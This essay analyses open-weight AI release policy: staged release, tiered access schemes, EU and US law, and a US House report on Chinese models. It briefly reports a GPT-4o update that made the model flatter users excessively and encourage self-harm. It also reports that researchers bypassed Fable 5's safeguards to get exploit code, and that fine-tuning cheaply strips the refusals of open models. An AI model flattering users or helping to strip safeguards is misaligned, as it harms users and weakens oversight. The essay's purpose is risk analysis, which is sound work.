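A downloaded model does not depend on its developer in this way. Someone who has the weights of Kimi K3, suitable hardware and free software to run them needs nothing more from Moonshot AI. If the model can write a working attack on a piece of software today, it will still be able to write that attack in five years.

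A model's knowledge goes out of date, though users can partly make up for that with a search tool. An attack stops working once a computer's owner fixes the flaw it exploits, so an old hacking model gradually becomes less dangerous to organisations that install updates promptly. Many organisations do not, and knowledge of dangerous biology does not expire in the same way.

Permanence is an advantage for honest users. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists a dependable base that the provider cannot change or withdraw as one of the benefits of open weights. A month earlier, Anthropic's customers had lost access to its best model.

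### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department used export controls three days later to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model.

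The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is correct, the suspension denied attackers very little of what Amazon had found, because they could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 instead.

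Access returned in steps, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could obey the order the same day and later restore access to some customers before others. No order could have controlled access to copies of Kimi K2.7 in this way. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost a model they were paying for. On Saturday 13 June, the day after the suspension, Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2 and promised to publish its weights within days. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the company's shares rose 32.8% on the Monday. A strong new model might have raised the price anyway, but the suspension gave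 foreign customers a good reason to look for a model that nobody could withdraw.

### Models withdrawn after people had copied them

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

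OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, kept offering WizardLM-2 to its customers. It also had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed, using 9,900 prompts meant to provoke content such as insults, threats and sexual material. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model Microsoft had built it from. OctoAI wanted customers for the model, so it had a reason to publish a good result, and the test did not cover dangerous abilities such as hacking. The model may well have been harmless, but people had spread it before anyone knew whether it was.

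In October 2025, Google withdrew Gemma only from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. It did so within hours of a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn that the model had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Google said people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which was not its intended use. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that developers could still use Gemma through the API or download it.

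Removing Gemma from the website made it less likely that a casual user would come across a false accusation. Blackburn had demanded that Google go further and shut the model down until it could control it. Google could also have closed the API, but it could not have shut down the copies on other people's computers.

People who never made a copy are the most exposed to such a withdrawal. Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved existing AI Studio projects that used Gemma. Users later reported in the Google developer forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working* that the hosted Gemma 3 models had stopped responding, although Gemma 4 still worked.

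### Repairing a model that people already have

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to fix the weakness that Amazon had found. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier applied to every Fable 5 user as soon as the model returned, and users cannot decline it. When it blocks a request, Anthropic's weaker Opus 4.8 model handles the request instead.

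Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it. Google eased the same problem on Android by updating Play services directly. Phone owners usually want a security fix because the flaw puts their own data at risk, but someone who uses a model to attack others has reason to keep the faulty version. Even an honest user may refuse an update that interferes with legitimate work, as Anthropic's classifier does.

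Inference providers make a released model easier to repair. If Moonshot AI found a serious fault in Kimi K3, a few large hosts could replace the weights for all their customers, and Moonshot could require this in its agreements with them. People who run their own copies would still have to replace the weights themselves.

The developer also has to find out that something is wrong, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point in arguing against open release of the most capable models. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect sources instead, such as misuse of a similar hosted model, altered versions posted publicly, and warnings shared between companies.

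A developer can also put a hidden signal in a model. The signal could help investigators identify the model or trace a harmful descendant to it, but it would not stop anyone from using the model. Casper and colleagues note that users can disable watermarks that depend on special software for generating text, so a lasting signal has to be in the weights themselves.

### Downloads that depend on the developer's server

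Some researchers are looking for an option between offering a model for download and hosting it as a service. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer could then end access by turning off its server.

Casper and colleagues describe two difficulties. The two computers must communicate for every token the language model produces, which slows it down. An attacker might also reconstruct the missing part or train a substitute for it. Researchers do not yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to keep back to prevent this.

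Other proposals tie a model to approved secure chips, or encrypt the weights so that only the developer can prepare inputs for them. The chips are specialised and expensive to adopt. The encryption currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues treat all these methods as possible steps before an open release, since users could not run the whole model independently. The methods are closer to Google's Android apps, which run on the phone but rely on Google's servers, than to AOSP.

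### Hardware as a partial brake

Downloading Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, so file size alone will not stop many people. Running the model is harder, because a fast service has to hold the weights in the memory of specialised chips, and few individuals own a server that can do this.

They can rent access instead. Willison noted that when Moonshot published the weights, most hosts on OpenRouter charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Someone who wants to avoid a host's supervision can rent a server and load a private copy.

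An attack can cost little even with a large model. UK AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the Claude models that UK AISI compared them to.

Hardware also limits use less over time, as new chips have more memory and rental prices fall. Engineers can compress weights to fit on fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality, although K3 has less room for compression than older models because it already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from smaller models. The file that Moonshot published in July 2026 will not change, but more people will probably be able to afford to run it every year.

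The cost of hardware does not delay everyone equally. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions. For an AI model as large as K3, he counts a group as having access only once it has both the weights and the means to use them. An attacker such as a state agency may already have the chips, while a defender such as a volunteer who maintains free software may not. In that case, the cost of hardware delays the defender longer.

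### What a delay is worth

Since a developer cannot undo a release, it has to look for serious dangers beforehand. Suppose that it offers a model as a hosted service for some weeks, and then publishes the weights unless it has found such a danger. Staging the release in this way is worthwhile if

p × d × m × H > b × w

where

- *p* is the chance that the model has a serious danger
- *d* is the chance that staging catches the danger, if there is one
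- *m* is the share of the harm that people could not cause with other available models
- *H* is the total harm if the danger goes unnoticed
- *b* is the benefit lost for each week that the weights are unavailable
- *w* is the number of weeks.

The left side is the harm that staging is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of waiting. *H* and *b* must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

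The following values are hypothetical: *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.4, *H* = 100, *b* = 0.5 and *w* = 2. The loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. If no other model could do the same harm, *m* is 1 and staging prevents 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 × 100 = 2, so the developer should wait. If other models could already do 70% of the harm, *m* is 0.3 and staging prevents only 0.6, which is too little to justify the wait.

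| *m* | *b* | Expected harm prevented | Benefit lost in two weeks | Is staging worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Breaks even |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the last row, the hosted service already provides half the benefit that users would get from the weights. This reduces the loss from waiting, because *b* covers only what the service cannot provide, such as private use or unrestricted fine-tuning.

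The developer has most control over *d*. If it runs no useful tests, or would publish the weights whatever it found, *d* is zero and no delay is worthwhile. The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 is therefore hard to assess without published safety results. A longer delay allows more testing, but each extra week may reveal less. If four weeks raised *d* from 0.4 to 0.5 in the example with *m* at 1, staging would prevent losses of 2.5 and cause losses of 2. The net gain would be 0.5, half the gain from a two-week delay.

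The formula assumes that a developer who finds a danger prevents all the harm, and it leaves out false alarms that keep a useful model from the public. It is also of little help with possible catastrophes, where *H* can be so large that a change in *p* too small to measure changes the answer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer can estimate *m* by testing what other models can do, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The value was low for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that two already downloadable models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical knowledge.

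UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model released just under seven months earlier, though UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

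The estimate may be slightly too long, since UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. The estimate is also not a prediction of how soon open models will match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. It used a different measure, so its figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

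If a developer published a model as capable as the best closed ones, attackers could not download an equivalent elsewhere, and *m* would initially be close to 1. It would fall when another open model caught up. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over two years and another company publishes an equally capable model after six months. Only the first six months of harm would then depend on the earlier release, so *m* would be 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25. With the other numbers from the first example, staging would not be worthwhile.

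This reasoning assumes that the other company goes ahead. Bengio and colleagues warn that even if *m* is low for each release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases.

The lag also gives defenders with access to the best closed models perhaps four to seven months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. A two-week delay adds only about 7% to 12% to that period, so a developer needs a better reason for so short a delay, such as a test that could change its decision.

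Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release. Commey treats the time each group needs as random, with a constant chance of success from one moment to the next. Under that assumption, the chance that defenders finish first is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders complete repairs, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. Suppose that defenders need four weeks on average, while attackers need about 1.05 years, as in Commey's baseline. A two-week head start would then succeed about 39% of the time, and a three-month one about 90%. Commey chose his baseline rather than measuring it, and the four weeks are also only an example.

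In the same baseline, defenders outside the selected group need about 1.43 years to find a substitute, longer than well-resourced attackers do, so withholding the weights gives those attackers an advantage. Publishing the weights would remove that advantage, but it would also help opportunistic criminals who had no other way to get such a model. Commey compared controlled access, a head start for defenders, and open release with and without safeguards, and found that each came out best under some assumptions.

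## Which tiered release schemes are proposed, and what does the law require?

Three recent proposals would tie a model's openness to how dangerous it is. All three would still let the public download less capable models. They differ over who should judge the danger and whether the public should ever be able to download a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

None of the three proposed schemes has legal force. In the European Union, a developer's duties depend partly on the model's licence and the amount of computing power used to train it. In the United States, the latest congressional recommendations on open weights concern only models from China.

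### Three schemes

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels research organisation Centre for Future Generations, proposes releasing models in tiers, but does not number the tiers or define the boundaries between them. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded safety thresholds but had clear scientific benefits, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. The precedent is UK Biobank, which releases health data only to approved researchers, who must keep it secure. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment for using a model without getting its weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would withhold the model.

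Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues would like formal international standards but expect them to develop too slowly. Until a government makes the thresholds binding, each developer would decide whether to follow them.

Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards or fine-tunes the model to do harm. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems.
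- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further precautions. The developer can stage the release, limit it to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offer a hosted service while it considers publishing the weights.
- **Red:** The model crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

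To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. No formula combines these judgments. A model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable next year, once organisations have improved their defences. Tse and colleagues also advise stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer of a hosted model can still block misuse.

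This framework leaves the decision to the developer, and Z.ai, which co-wrote it with Concordia AI, is an open-weight developer. The framework recommends an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed ones, but names no outside body that could overrule the developer.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give the decision to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute. It has these tiers:

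- **Tier 1, AI for Learning:** Developers deliberately limit what these models can do. Anyone can download them and use them anonymously.
- **Tier 2, AI for Exploration:** These models are substantially more capable but below the frontier. Some have open weights. For the stronger ones, users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- **Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI:** These models are "at or near the frontier". Vetted organisations use them through a hosted service or a similar arrangement, and the public cannot download them.

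The independent body would rate each model from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field of use (*D*), and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Autonomy is rated from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. Levels 3 and 4 push a model towards Tier 3. For example, a coding model rated 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy would be in Tier 3, whatever its other ratings.

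Under a further rule, a model whose safeguards testers can remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. TamperBench removed the refusals of every model it tested, so a strict examiner might approve few Tier 2 models for open release.

### One model under all three schemes

Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier. It can also work alone for hours, using tools and acting on other computers. The developer wants to publish the weights under the MIT licence.

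Under the scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, access to the model would depend on a threshold that the safety institutes have yet to set. If the model exceeds it, verified researchers could probably download the model, because security researchers have an obvious use for it. Everyone else would use a sandbox or wait. But one dishonest or careless researcher could leak the weights, as somebody did with Meta's first Llama model.

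Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer would fine-tune the model to be as good at hacking as possible and compare the result with the red line. If the model crossed the line, the developer would suspend the release. Otherwise, the model would probably be in the yellow zone. Vetted security companies could try it first, then paying customers, and the developer could publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of this approach, and Z.ai published that model's weights within two weeks.

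The framework is less clear about how much testing this model needs. Models level with the closed frontier are supposed to undergo standard evaluations, while those "well below" it may undergo simplified ones. A model four months behind fits neither description, so the developer would have to choose which evaluations to run.

The model is near the frontier and acts with little supervision, so under MAIAM it would be in Tier 3 on both capability and autonomy. The developer could not publish the weights. Security companies could apply to use the model, but would not get a copy.

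| | *Beyond the Binary* | Concordia AI and Z.ai | MAIAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Safety institutes, with outside specialists | The developer, using the framework's red lines | An independent body |
| Likely result | Download for verified researchers, if the model exceeds the threshold | Hosted service first, then public weights, unless the model crosses a red line | Hosted or similar access for vetted organisations |
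| Can a volunteer programmer get the weights? | Only with researcher credentials | Probably, after a delay | No |
| Can a criminal get the weights? | Only through a leak or false credentials | Yes, once they are public | Only through a leak or theft |

The results could also change over time. If closed models were far ahead a year later, the developer could treat its model as well below the frontier and publish it with less testing, even though the model could still carry out the same attacks. The model's autonomy rating under MAIAM would not fall just because other models had improved, so the weights could stay closed. Keeping them closed is safer if many computers still have the flaws the model can find, but unnecessary if attackers already have something better.

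### Do gates concentrate power and slow defenders?

Defenders of open release object that gated access leaves a few companies and officials in control of a technology many people need. With open weights, a security team can adapt a model and run it on its own computers during an attack, without sending confidential data to a supplier. Tse and colleagues also list benefits such as more competition among developers, better support for languages that large companies neglect, and wider influence over AI governance.

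During a break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, American hosted models refused the company's requests, but the open-weight model it used, GLM-5.2, did not. This supports the point about defenders, though GLM-5.2 was less capable at hacking than the hypothetical model. The case shows that defenders need some unrestricted model, but not necessarily that every strong model should be public.

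MAIAM concedes that limiting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, but argues that a broad Tier 2 and vetted access to Tier 3 would reduce the problem. That depends on who passes the vetting, and how quickly. Tier 3 is for "vetted organizations", which suits a bank better than a volunteer who maintains software that the bank uses. The vetting process would need a way for such volunteers to qualify, and a way to appeal.

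Özcan and colleagues say that if some models become too dangerous for any open tier, the safest course may be to keep them closed, even though this would leave most of the world without access. They would want governments, safety institutes and technical experts to agree on that decision. Countries without their own frontier developers would bear much of the burden, so a decision by only a few governments would have little legitimacy.

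Mark Zuckerberg has argued that open models are safer than closed ones because more people can find their faults. Nobel and colleagues partly agree. Outsiders can test an open-weight model thoroughly, but without the training data they often cannot tell why a fault arose or correct its cause. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can usually do both. Verified researchers could do much of the same testing, so the argument is stronger for giving access to many independent testers than for giving it to everyone.

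### Does partial openness serve large companies?

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) raise a different objection in *Open (For Business)*, where they argue that some companies use "open" AI to entrench their dominance. A company that publishes a model can set the standards that others follow and benefit from the unpaid work of outside developers. By this account, a layered release is good business because outsiders improve the open layer while the company sells the closed one.

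*The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that Google open-sourced Android in the hope of competing with Apple. It compares this with IBM's billion-dollar investment in Linux, which IBM made because it feared Microsoft's dominance. In both cases a large company used openness to challenge a stronger rival. Google later used Android to protect its own dominance, and the European courts objected to its contracts rather than to the open code.

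The dominance argument is therefore a reason to examine the terms of a release, not to oppose open releases in general. It also applies to schemes that keep the top tier closed. If only a few companies can afford to build and host Tier 3 models, a safety rule may protect those companies from competition as well as protecting the public. An independent examiner would help only if it applied the same tests to all of those companies.

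### Is restraint useless if rivals publish?

A developer that withholds a model may achieve little if a competitor publishes an equivalent. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

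Their earlier report makes a starker comparison between Anthropic's closed Opus 4 model and DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Anthropic put extra protections on Opus 4 because of the risk that it could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. R1 then scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common test that could have settled the question.

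MAIAM answers that tiers would make uncontrolled frontier releases rarer and more expensive, though some developers in some countries would publish anyway. Even a temporary gap gives defenders time, and the staging calculation shows that its value depends on how soon an equivalent model appears. The objection is strongest against a long delay by one company acting alone, and weaker against a rule that covers most of the developers capable of building such a model.

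Rivals may also become less willing to publish their models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If it imposed such restrictions, American and European developers could no longer assume that a Chinese equivalent would soon be available to everyone.

### The EU exemption for open-source models

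The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that a licence missing any of the four rights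 does not qualify.

The provider also cannot charge for the model, a condition that CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises as "no monetisation". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement on them.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, even if the models are open-source.

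A common approximation for the number of operations in pre-training is

6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 60 billion parameters per token, it needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold. Training after that stage adds to the total. The figure is easy to check but measures danger poorly. GLM-5.3, for example, gained its extra hacking skill from later training on an existing base model.

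A plain MIT licence grants all four rights without payment. If the developer also publishes the required information and the model does not pose systemic risk, the exemption should apply.

A licence with a revenue clause would probably not qualify. Under the Kimi K3 licence, for example, a large hosting company has no right to use the model commercially until it signs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. That company therefore lacks one of the four rights, and if the agreement requires payment, the licence also conflicts with the ban on monetisation. The clause in the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review instead of a payment, so the missing right is the only problem.

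| | No systemic risk | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MIT licence, with the required information published | Exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative | No exemption; further safety and security duties |
| MIT text plus a revenue clause | Probably no exemption; all the ordinary duties apply | No exemption; further safety and security duties |

A developer can thus lose the exemption for the whole model because of a clause that affects only a handful of companies. The loss is modest, since it mainly means having to produce documentation, which a competent developer could do. Developers of the most powerful models have these duties whatever licence they choose.

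The rules rarely apply to people who modify a model after its release. The guidelines treat them as new providers mainly when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the smaller model in the example, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way would usually have no duties as a provider.

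The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 without changing this arrangement. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July as the date the amending regulation entered into force. The regulation mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2027 and 2028. Addleshaw Goddard's list of key changes (2026) does not include the open-source exemption.

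According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, one amendment gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. A company that publishes a model and also sells a chatbot based on it would therefore have the same supervisor for both, while another company's product built on the same weights might have a different one.

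### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law has a separate tier or exemption for downloadable weights, so these duties apply whether a developer hosts a model or lets people download it.

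The duty to report incidents will produce less information about open weights, because developers cannot monitor downloaded copies.

No federal law limits how capable an open-weight model may be. Broader bills on frontier AI were still before Congress in early December 2026. If Congress gives a regulator power to block dangerous models, the regulator would have to act before a model's weights are published to have much effect on open weights.

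One federal bill singles out open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) says it would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill distinguishes models by origin rather than by danger, as the three tiered schemes do.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

Two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, took a similar approach in a report published on 20 November 2026 on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report followed an investigation that began in April.

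Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not have shown how much they relied on these models.

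The chairs made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems and have a narrow waiver process. The chairs also want the government to support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically, and develop a standard for recording where a model came from. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models and other components inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned from such a list that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi model before an outsider discovered it.

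These are recommendations to Congress and the government, and they have no force yet. The chairs justify them by comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of network equipment. Small American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is reasonable for a model embedded deep in a product. But a company can run downloaded weights on American servers, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) says the committees themselves considered this a substantial protection against sending user data to China. DoorDash's answers suggest that most such models are also much easier to replace than a radio tower.

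The restrictions would do less to stop attackers. The report estimates that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports that someone breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for federal contractors would not have stopped that person from downloading it.

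The chairs' recommendations would keep the hypothetical flaw-finding model out of federal contract work if a Chinese company made it, but they could not stop criminals from using it. If an American company made it, the recommendations might help pay for its release.
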